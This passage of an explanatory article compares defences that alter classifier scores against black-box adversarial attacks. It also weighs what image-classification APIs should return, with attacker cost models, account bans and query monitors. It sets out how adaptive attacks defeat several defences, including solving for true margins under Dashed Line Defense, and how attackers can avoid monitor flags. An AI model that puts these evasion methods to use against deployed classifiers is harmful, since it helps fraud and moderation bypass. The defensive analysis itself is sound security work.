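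Chen and colleagues also wanted the scores to remain useful to honest customers, so their method adjusts the logits to match both the altered margin and a calibrated confidence. Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that the classifier is right on 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence. On CIFAR-10, the average calibration error fell from 3.52% to 2.46%, and accuracy stayed almost the same. After 2,500 queries of Square Attack with a maximum change of 8/255, the defended network classified 80.59% of the images correctly, compared with 67.44% for an adversarially trained network.

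The linear version is weak against an attacker who knows about the reversal and looks for higher margins instead of lower ones. Chen and colleagues tested this with 100 queries, and accuracy under attack fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. They therefore proposed a second version, AAA-sine, in which the reported margin alternately rises and falls. It kept 76.41% accuracy in the same test.

An attacker can get past AAA-sine by changing direction more than once. Without the calibration adjustment, the reported margin has a low point where the true margin is about 4.3 and a high point where it is about 1.7. An attacker starting just above 4.3 can lower the reported margin to the low point, raise it to the high point and then lower it to zero. *Random Logit Scaling* tested an attack that changes direction whenever it makes no progress for ten steps. On CIFAR-10, this raised Square Attack's success rate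 against AAA-sine from 45.8% to 81.4%, but the average number of queries rose from 115 to 2,946.

Dashed Line Defense, which Fu and colleagues presented in May 2026, makes both directions unreliable. It divides each interval into narrow strips that alternate between two formulas. With the published settings, a true margin $l$ between 0 and 6 appears as $1.8 + 0.7l$ in one strip and $1.8 - 0.3l$ in the next. The table shows the margins an attacker would see while steadily approaching a mistake, again without AAA's calibration adjustment.

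| True margin | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 1.90 | 0.26 | 4.67 |
| 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 3.9 | 2.10 | 0.50 | 4.53 |
| 3.8 | 2.20 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

An attack that always keeps the lowest value would stop at 0.60, because all further progress within the interval appears as a higher value.

Fu and colleagues tested four versions of Square Attack: the ordinary one, one that reversed direction when it got stuck, and two that sometimes accepted an image that seemed worse for the attack. The table shows the accuracy that remained after the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, all of which the undefended RegNet-Y network had initially classified correctly. The maximum change was 0.05 and the budget was 2,500 queries.

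| Defence | Ordinary Square Attack | Most successful of the four versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| AAA-linear | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| AAA-sine | 61.7% | 41.5% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 76.4% | 66.3% |

AAA-linear was the best defence against the ordinary attack but the worst against an attacker who adapted to it, though still better than no defence. Dashed Line Defense held up much better, but the test was not very demanding. The version of the attack that did best against Dashed Line Defense accepts images that seem worse for the attacker, with a probability that declines over time. This version is weak in general, and even the undefended network kept 61.5% accuracy against it.

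A stronger attack seems possible, although Fu and colleagues argue that the attacker can't tell which formula produced a reported margin. In the lowest interval, one formula always gives more than 1.8 and the other always gives less, so an attacker who knows the settings can solve for the true margin. A reported 4.53 means (4.53 − 1.8)/0.7 = 3.9, and a reported 0.60 means (1.8 − 0.60)/0.3 = 4.0. None of the four tested versions does this. The service could keep the settings secret, but an attacker might infer them from the jumps in the scores.

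The formulas alternate in a fixed pattern because, if the service chose between them at random, an attacker could repeat a query until both values appeared, then always use the higher one, which falls as the true margin falls. Fu and colleagues calculate that this would take five queries on average when both formulas are equally likely. The correct figure is three, because after the first answer, each further query has a 50% chance of showing the other value.

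### Choosing scores that point the wrong way

Javeri and colleagues' Gradient Confusion Defense uses the model's weights to decide how to alter the scores. It calculates how the logits respond to each pixel, then looks for scores whose apparent gradient points as far as possible from the true one. It limits the total change to the scores and keeps the original label's score the highest. Because it always returns the same scores for the same image, averaging repeated queries doesn't help the attacker.

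In ten Square Attack runs on CIFAR-10, the apparent gradient differed from the true one by about 25 to 28 degrees on average. Under AAA, the average difference quickly settled at 8 to 10 degrees. Javeri and colleagues also prove that if two gradients differ by an angle $\theta$, the probability that a small random step changes the two losses in opposite directions is about $\theta/180°$. At 27 degrees, that is 15%, so the attacker would still get about 85% of comparisons right.

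An error rate of 15% would slow the attack, but it seems too low to explain how much the attack's success fell. The researchers acknowledge that their angle measurements don't prove what caused the improvement.

### The October 2026 comparison

Javeri and colleagues compared several defences on the same CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-18, with a maximum change of 0.05 and a budget of 1,000 queries. The first three columns of figures show how often each attack succeeded.

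| Defence | Square Attack | SignHunter | Bandit | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.0% | – |
| Input noise | 80.5% | 66.5% | 41.5% | 1 |
| Logit noise | 64.1% | 38.8% | 47.7% | 0.6 |
| Random logit scaling | 47.3% | 21.1% | 25.1% | 0 |
| AAA-sine | 43.4% | 32.1% | 38.1% | 0.1 |
| Gradient Confusion | 30.7% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 0 |

Gradient Confusion did best against Square Attack, and the attacks that still succeeded took only 11 queries on average. For many of those images, the random starting stripes or a few early squares were probably enough to fool the classifier. Altering the scores can't prevent a mistake that the attacker finds before making much use of them.

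The defences ranked differently on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Without a defence, Square Attack succeeded on 97.9% of images, compared with 33.8% against Gradient Confusion and 26.7% against AAA-sine. Javeri and colleagues then tested two adaptive versions of Square Attack on this network, one that averaged ten answers and one that reversed direction when it got stuck. The more successful version fooled the network on 40.5% of images with AAA-sine, 36.2% with random logit scaling and 30.1% with Gradient Confusion.

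The 30.1% figure understates the risk with Gradient Confusion, because the ordinary attack had already succeeded on 33.8%. Neither adaptive version was a good test of this defence, since averaging is meant to counter randomness and reversing direction is meant to counter AAA. An attack designed for Gradient Confusion might do better.

The papers on AAA, *Random Logit Scaling*, *Counter-Samples*, Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion each rank their own method first, but the order depends on the settings and attacks they chose. Javeri and colleagues used scaling factors between 0.5 and 10 and found AAA-sine slightly better than random logit scaling against Square Attack on CIFAR-10. *Random Logit Scaling* used factors between 0.5 and 1,000 and found its own method slightly better. In Fu and colleagues' tests, plain input noise beat AAA-sine on all three networks once the attacker could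 adapt. Javeri and colleagues did not include Dashed Line Defense, so the two newest methods have not been tested under the same conditions.

### What honest customers receive

A defense can keep the right label and still make the scores inaccurate. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, Javeri and colleagues added up the absolute changes to all the scores, a total that can range from 0 to 2.

| Defence | Average total change | Largest total change |
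|---|---|---|
| Input noise | 0.11 | 1.03 |
| Logit noise | 0.26 | 1.77 |
| AAA-sine | 0.28 | 1.60 |
| Random logit scaling | 0.33 | 1.74 |
| Gradient Confusion | 0.58 | 1.25 |

Since the scores sum to one, a total change of 0.58 means that 0.29 has moved from some classes to others. For instance, a confidence of 0.90 could fall to 0.61. The average change exceeds the researchers' limit of 0.5, possibly because their method rescales the scores and restores the correct label after the optimisation.

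Random logit scaling usually overstates confidence, because about 95% of the factors between 0.5 and 10 are greater than 1. If a two-class network is only 55% confident, the average factor of 5.25 raises this to 74%. A customer who has a person check low-confidence images would therefore miss many doubtful ones. *Random Logit Scaling* reports that the method raised average calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 2.7% to 4.0%, and recommends it mainly where the label matters more than the exact confidence.

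AAA improves calibration but still changes individual scores substantially. Both can happen because calibration compares average confidence with average accuracy over many images. The altered scores may therefore help a customer who relies on the average but mislead one who compares two particular images.

AAA and Gradient Confusion each add only about 15% to the time needed to classify an image. For ImageNet, Gradient Confusion limits the extra computation by optimising 20 of the 1,000 scores.

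### When the attacker ignores the scores

Random logit scaling, AAA, Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion all aim to leave the predicted label unchanged. A label-only attack uses only that label, so it receives essentially the same answers as it would from an undefended classifier. Both *Random Logit Scaling* and Fu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

This greatly weakens the results for untargeted attacks. DPAttack, the label-only attack described earlier, needed only 180 queries on average against an undefended ResNet-50. It should do equally well if one of these defences alters the scores. The success rates of 30% to 41% on the transformer therefore apply only to attackers who keep using the scores.

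Altering the scores helps more against targeted attacks than untargeted ones, because an attacker who switches to using labels alone faces a much harder and slower attack. Chen and colleagues ran a targeted Square Attack on CIFAR-10 with a maximum change of 8/255 and 2,500 queries. The undefended network's accuracy fell to 2.84%, while the network with the AAA-linear defence kept an accuracy of 91.62%.

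Input noise can also interfere with label-only attacks, because it sometimes changes the label of an image near the decision boundary. A binary search for the boundary may then go in the wrong direction. Byun and colleagues found the noise effective against the four label-only attacks among the eight they tested. An attacker can repeat each query and take the most common label, but this again requires more queries.

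## What should a classifier's API return, and to whom?

A classifier's API (application programming interface) lets customers' programs send it queries and receive answers. The API should return the least detail that the customer's task requires, and many tasks need only a label or a rough level of confidence. But cutting detail does little by itself to prevent an untargeted attack. At 2025 and 2026 prices, returning labels instead of scores adds 3 to 48 cents to the cost of fooling an ordinary image classifier once. A service gains more by making banned accounts expensive to replace, provided its monitor detects the attack in time.

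### What customers do with scores

A score lets customers decide for themselves how cautious to be. Suppose a moderation classifier returns the probability $p$ that an image is indecent. If letting an indecent image through costs the customer $c_m$ and removing a harmless one costs $c_r$, removal is the cheaper choice when

$$p\,c_m > (1-p)\,c_r, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{c_r}{c_r + c_m}$$

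The developers of a children's app might consider a missed image nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, and so remove everything that scores above 0.1. A medical archive might consider a wrongful removal four times as bad as a miss, and so set its threshold at 0.8. A service that returns only labels has to pick one threshold for both.

This rule assumes that the score is calibrated. To check, a careful customer might collect 400 images with scores near 0.8, ask people to label them, and see whether about 320 are indecent. Even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated, chance would typically move that count by about eight images, or two percentage points. Rounding the scores to two decimals changes each by at most half a point, which makes no practical difference to the check.

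Other customers automate the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a person. If a company handles 10,000 images a day and 5% of them score between 0.3 and 0.7, its reviewers see 500 images a day. Three levels of confidence would be enough to pick these out. With labels alone, the company could only review a random 500, of which about 25 would be doubtful.

Auditors need the most detail. Labels let them compare a classifier's error rates for two groups of people, but only at the threshold the service has chosen. With scores, they can compare them at every threshold a customer might choose. Scores can also reveal a weakness before it causes mistakes. If a face classifier is right about everyone in both groups, but with an average confidence of 0.95 for one group and 0.60 for the other, worse lighting will probably cause errors for the second group first.

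Most customers compare scores between different images, whereas an attacker compares near-copies, so a service can remove detail that matters more to the attacker. In the logistic example, raising and lowering the first input by 0.1 gave scores of 0.769 and 0.690. An attacker could still estimate the slope if these were rounded to two decimals. If the service reports only which fifth of the scale a score falls in, both scores become "0.6 to 0.8" and the attacker learns nothing from the pair. A customer with a review queue could still use that range.

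An attacker can exploit the edges of coarse bands. When the true score is 0.605, a tiny change to the image can push the score into the next band, and the attacker can follow that edge with label-only attack methods.

### The options compared

The query counts in this table are the earlier averages for untargeted attacks on an undefended ResNet-50.

| What the API returns | Cost of an attack | Effect on monitoring | What customers can still do |
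|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | Lowest, about 74 queries | Attacks are short, and at least one monitor is easier to evade | All the uses above |
| Top few scores | About the same if untargeted, higher if the target class is not on the list | Little change, except that targeted attacks take longer | Set thresholds and run review queues, but not audit every class |
| Scores rounded to two decimals | Much higher for attacks with tiny probes, little higher for those with large moves | Probes lie further apart but are still near-copies | Nearly all the uses above |
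| Coarse bands | Probably between rounded scores and labels | Attacks probably take longer | Run review queues and set approximate thresholds |
| Label only | About 180 queries, and many more if targeted | More queries to catch, but some monitors miss more label-only attacks | Measure error rates at the service's own threshold |
| Full scores for vetted customers, labels for everyone else | The label-only cost, unless the attacker gets a vetted account | Staff can trace each score to a known customer | All the uses above for vetted customers only |

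The entries for coarse bands are an inference, because the attack papers discussed earlier measured full scores and labels but not bands.

If vetted and unvetted customers query the same model, an attacker with one vetted account can use its scores to build an adversarial example and then submit it through the public interface. The public interface would accept it on the first try, and monitoring only that interface would reveal no earlier near-copies. The score interface therefore needs stricter monitoring, even though its customers seem more trustworthy.

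The customer who pays for the classifier is often not the person whose image it classifies. A photo-sharing company may need scores to run its review queue, but the people who upload photographs only need to know whether their photographs were accepted. If the company keeps the scores on its own servers, an attacker who is one of its users has only the labels to work with. The company loses nothing by doing this, but it would lose its review queue if the provider removed scores from the API.

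### The attacker's bill

The cost of one adversarial example is roughly

$$C = \frac{q}{1000}\,r + b\,a$$

where $q$ is the number of queries, $r$ the price per 1,000 queries, $b$ the number of accounts that the service bans along the way, and $a$ the cost of replacing one.

API prices vary widely. Oracle charges $0.25 per 1,000 images for classification. Google Cloud's *Vision API Product Search pricing* lists $4.50 per 1,000 predictions, after the first 1,000 free, for matching photographs against a product catalogue. Google's general image service is probably priced in between, since it cost $1.50 per 1,000 queries in 2019 and the software directory GetApp still lists $1.50 as its starting price. Google Cloud bills each feature separately, so an attacker who requests only labels pays for one unit per image.

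The next table shows what the query counts from earlier sections would cost at the lowest and highest of these prices, without free allowances. The counts come from laboratory classifiers, so the table gives only the rough scale of the bill, and fooling these two services could take a different number of queries.

| Attack | Queries | At $0.25 per 1,000 | At $4.50 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, all scores (Square Attack) | 74 | $0.02 | $0.33 |
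| Untargeted, label only (DPAttack) | 180 | $0.05 | $0.81 |
| Targeted, all scores (NES, 2018) | 11,550 | $2.89 | $52 |
| Targeted, label only (NES, 2018) | 2.7 million | $675 | $12,150 |

No plausible price per query would deter anyone with a serious motive from an untargeted attack. Few honest customers would pay $100 per 1,000 queries, and even at that price Square Attack would cost only $7.40. For targeted attacks, hiding the scores makes a large difference to the 2018 methods, but newer label-only attacks would make that difference considerably smaller.

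Banning accounts raises the attacker's bill much more. Suppose the service runs the 2019 monitor by Chen and colleagues and bans an account each time it is flagged, and that a replacement account costs the attacker $1. Square Attack's 74 queries would trigger one ban. At Oracle's price, that ban would raise the bill from 2 cents to $1.02.

Label-only NES on CIFAR-10 is an expensive case, averaging 325,200 queries and 6,377 flags against that monitor. At $4.50 per 1,000 queries and $1 for a new account after each flag, the queries cost $1,463 and the accounts $6,377, for a total of $7,840. If a new account costs $10, the total is about $65,000.

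Accounts cost the attacker more than queries whenever

$$a > \frac{q}{b}\cdot\frac{r}{1000}$$

The ratio $q/b$ is the number of queries an attacker gets from each account before losing it. At 51 queries per ban, replacing accounts costs more than the queries themselves once each new account costs more than 1.3 cents at Oracle's price, or 23 cents at the higher Google price. These thresholds don't depend on the length of the attack, as long as the monitor triggers at least one ban. If the monitor misses the attack, the price of an account hardly matters.

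Free allowances make accounts an even larger share of the attacker's costs relative to queries. If every account gets 1,000 free queries and lasts for only 51, the attacker never pays for a query. The review site G2 lists $300 in free credits for new customers of Google's image service. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, that would buy 200,000 queries, enough for about 2,700 runs of Square Attack on an undefended network.

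The cost of a replacement account is much less certain than the price of a query. According to an anonymous 2022 reply in *Google Vision API pricing*, a thread on Google's developer forum, customers need a billing account even to use the free units. A billing account is harder to get than an email address, but the campaigns Anthropic described show that a well-funded group can get accounts in bulk.

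An attacker can also try to keep a single account by never triggering a flag. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of this for the attack that did best against their monitor. Without a monitor, that attack took 13,400 queries and about $20. With the monitor, it triggered 97 flags. If the monitor stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker has to send about that many unrelated images to avoid each flag, which raises the cost to about $1,500. If the monitor instead stores every query for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait that long 97 times, which takes more than a year.

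By these figures, avoiding 97 bans costs the attacker roughly $1,480 extra, or about $15 per ban. If a new account costs less than that, it is cheaper to accept the bans. The estimate favours the attacker in one respect, because it assumes that the attacker knows which query will trigger each flag.

Limiting the rate of queries slows an attack down. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a software-security foundation, gives the example of an attack with 10,000 queries at one per minute, which takes about seven days. At the same rate, 2.7 million queries would take five years, but DPAttack's 180 would take three hours and Square Attack's 74 just over one. OWASP's planning figure for an attacker who doesn't know the model is "thousands of queries". Untargeted attacks on ordinary image classifiers need fewer than that, so a service that set its limits by this figure would let them through.

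### What providers return

Commercial practice varies, even among services that do similar work. The image-labelling services of Google and Amazon, as described earlier, return precise scores.

Moderation services differ more in what they return. In 2025, OpenAI's moderation endpoint returned a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harmful content. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety returned severity levels, by default 0, 2, 4 and 6. Google's SafeSearch feature, which looks for explicit images, returned one of five likelihoods from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Customers evidently find coarse bands useful enough to pay for, so moderation in general doesn't require precise scores. But severity differs from confidence. A classifier can be certain that an image is only mildly violent, so customers can't tell from a severity level which answers are doubtful.

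Language models can also work as classifiers. A developer might ask one whether a comment is abusive and tell it to answer "yes" or "no". The model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the API returns the probability of "yes", the developer can use it as a score. In 2025, OpenAI's API could return log probabilities for up to the 20 most likely tokens at each position for some of its models, while Anthropic's API returned only text.

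The attacks in this field don't carry over to text directly, because words can't be changed by tiny numerical amounts. An attacker has to replace whole words or characters and see which version scores better. The classifier's probability would still help, because it shows progress before the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

### What the official and community guides recommend

NIST (2025), the American standards institute, published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and ways to reduce their effects, mainly to give the field a shared vocabulary for later standards and practice guides to build on. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and OWASP offer detailed advice on an API's output.

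MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. MITRE advises services to limit outputs to what the application requires, which may mean rounding or withholding confidence scores and logits, or withholding class rankings or even labels. Adversarial examples are one of several reasons MITRE gives; another is that detailed outputs make a model easier to copy. To make copying harder, a service may still want to return less even if it finds the benefit against untargeted attacks too small.

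OWASP gives similar advice and lists rounding, coarse ranges and complete removal as options. It makes an exception where confidence is essential to the task, as in medical decision support. A doctor who learns only that a scan "shows a tumour" can't tell a near-certain finding from a marginal one. Even in such cases, OWASP recommends returning as little as possible, by rounding the number or adding noise.

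Rounding seems a better choice than random noise for scores shown to a doctor. An attacker can average the noise away, but the doctor normally sees one answer and gets its full error. Rounding to two decimals causes a smaller error of known size. OWASP tells services to measure how much protection they gain from less detailed scores instead of assuming it, because the effect depends on the model and the data.

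Both organisations recommend limiting queries. MITRE suggests setting limits per user, key, organisation or device, and combining short-term limits with longer-term quotas. It warns that attackers may spread requests over many accounts or use stolen credentials, and that limits may not stop an attack that needs few requests.

OWASP also suggests a cap on total use across all customers, to defend against attacks from many accounts. This could help against a campaign of millions of queries, but not much against a single adversarial example, because 180 extra queries are less than 0.02% of the traffic at a service that answers a million a day.

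To make new accounts more expensive, OWASP suggests multi-factor authentication, puzzles that are hard for programs to solve, and identity checks. An honest customer goes through these checks once, while an attacker who loses 97 accounts goes through them 97 times. But an attacker can avoid them by using stolen accounts, whose real owners have already passed.

OWASP also mentions a trend in confidence across a series of similar inputs, which the monitor by Lee and colleagues looks for.

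### Scores in the headers of an email

The best-documented case in which exposed scores mattered involves the spam filter of Proofpoint, an email-security company. Proofpoint wrote details of its spam scoring into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security collected these scores, trained a copy of the filter on them, and used the copy to learn how to write emails that the real filter would rate more favourably.

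Someone who wasn't a customer could get the scores by writing to an address that didn't exist, because a mail server behind Proofpoint's filter could bounce the message back with the scores still in its headers. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) recommends a setting that prevents these bounces by checking whether the recipient exists before passing a message on. Customers can also remove the scoring header. Proofpoint says customers mainly use the header to see scoring results in other services, and that removing it doesn't affect how well the product works.

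Proofpoint disputed how serious the problem was and rated its severity 3.7 out of 10. It pointed out that the copied score was an interim value that didn't directly decide whether to block a message, that the engine handled spam, not malware, and that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the copy would soon be out of date, though Proofpoint had an interest in playing the problem down. They don't affect the case for removing the header, because by Proofpoint's own account the filter didn't need it.

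This was a transfer attack, not a gradient estimate, so Proofpoint would have seen many emails but not necessarily a series of near-copies. A query monitor like the one described earlier might have missed it.

The general problem is common enough that MITRE lists it as a separate technique, *Discover AI Model Outputs*, in which attackers find unnecessarily exposed class scores in logs or API responses. A service that returns only labels should therefore also check its error messages, debugging output and any files it sends to customers for scores.

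### How often real attackers use these methods

In the recorded cases where criminals fooled classifiers, they used simpler methods than gradient estimation. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three ratings for the evidence behind each technique in *ATLAS*. A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident.

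In the July 2026 version of the catalogue, MITRE rates black-box optimisation, which includes score-based attacks, as "Demonstrated". It gives the same rating to transfer attacks and attacks with full access to the model. Among these ways of making an adversarial example, it rates only manual modification, in which someone repeatedly changes an input by hand until it works, as "Realized".

The recorded case closest to the attacks in this field is a 2020 exercise at Microsoft. The company's Azure Red Team, whose job is to attack Microsoft's own products, planned to use an automated system that kept altering an image until a new product misclassified it. MITRE also lists the Proofpoint case as an exercise. It lists another in which researchers at Skylight Cyber found that adding a certain string of text to the end of a malicious file made the antivirus product Cylance overlook it.

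Real fraudsters have beaten facial-recognition checks without knowing the classifier's scores. Between October 2020 and December 2021, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California after getting past the automated identity checks of the company ID.me. He put photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences and wore the same wig in the selfie that the system compared with the licence. In Shanghai, two people deceived the tax office's facial-recognition system by hijacking the camera feed and fraudulently collected $77 million.

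These cases suggest that attackers choose the easiest method that works, and wearing a wig is easier than running an optimisation program. But they are weak evidence that score-based attacks are rare. MITRE's ratings record whether anyone has reported a technique in an incident, not how often attackers use it. The victim of an attack on an image classifier may also have nothing to report, because honest customers get wrong labels too, and only a service that stores its queries could tell the difference afterwards.

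The man in the California fraud case received at least $3.4 million, or about $19,000 per claim if he filed 180, which is more than the $12,150 cost of the most expensive attack in the table above. Charging for queries or hiding scores would not make an attack unprofitable when a classifier guards large payments, so the service needs other checks before it pays out.

### The case for returning less, and the objections

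The argument for returning no more than the user needs is that an attacker can open an account and receive whatever customers receive. Scores make an attack easier, and many customers never use them. The service can withhold scores by default without leaving those customers worse off, and customers who need scores can ask for them.

The argument depends most on the claim that many customers don't use the detailed scores. A provider that doesn't know whether this is true can find out by making the scores opt-in. If hardly anyone opts in, the provider loses nothing by hiding the scores from everyone else. But the policy protects very little if nearly all customers opt in, because an attacker who does the same won't stand out.

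Hiding scores doesn't prevent label-only or transfer attacks. It gives little protection against untargeted attacks, since the attacker's bill rises only from 2 to 5 cents at the lower price, and none against a transfer attack prepared entirely offline. But scores save a targeted attacker more money, and every additional query gives a monitor another chance to detect the attack. A small benefit is enough to justify a measure that has almost no downside, such as dropping the eighth decimal from a confidence score, but not to justify taking scores away from customers who rely on them.

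A more serious objection is that hiding scores hurts auditors and the public. A service could partly address this by giving full scores, under closer monitoring, to auditors who sign a contract and prove their identity. Many audits also don't need immediate answers, so a service could accept a fixed set of photographs and return all the scores the next day. An attacker needs each answer to choose the next query, so a search of 74 steps that takes seconds today would take more than two months. The service would also have to refuse sets full of near-copies, because an attacker could otherwise test many changes in one batch.

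That arrangement works for auditing fairness or calibration but not robustness, because a robustness auditor has to send near-copies. Such an auditor needs direct access to the scores, and preferably to the weights. The provider also has a conflict of interest if it alone decides who qualifies, since it could turn away its critics. An outside body could decide instead, as long as the provider agrees in advance to accept its decisions.

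The last objection is that secrecy does not replace a robust model. OWASP partly agrees, warning that hiding confidence can resemble gradient masking, a fragile defence when used alone because the same adversarial examples still exist and are only harder to find. However, a service can both hide its scores and harden its model, and MITRE recommends hardening alongside limits on outputs and queries.

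Hiding scores is dangerous when it misleads the provider itself. If the developers test their classifier only through the restricted API, their attacks will fail more often and the model will seem more robust than it is. They should therefore test it with the weights and full scores before they restrict what others can see. If the model turns out to be fragile, they will know how much they are relying on the restrictions and can avoid using it for decisions where one wrong label would cause serious harm.
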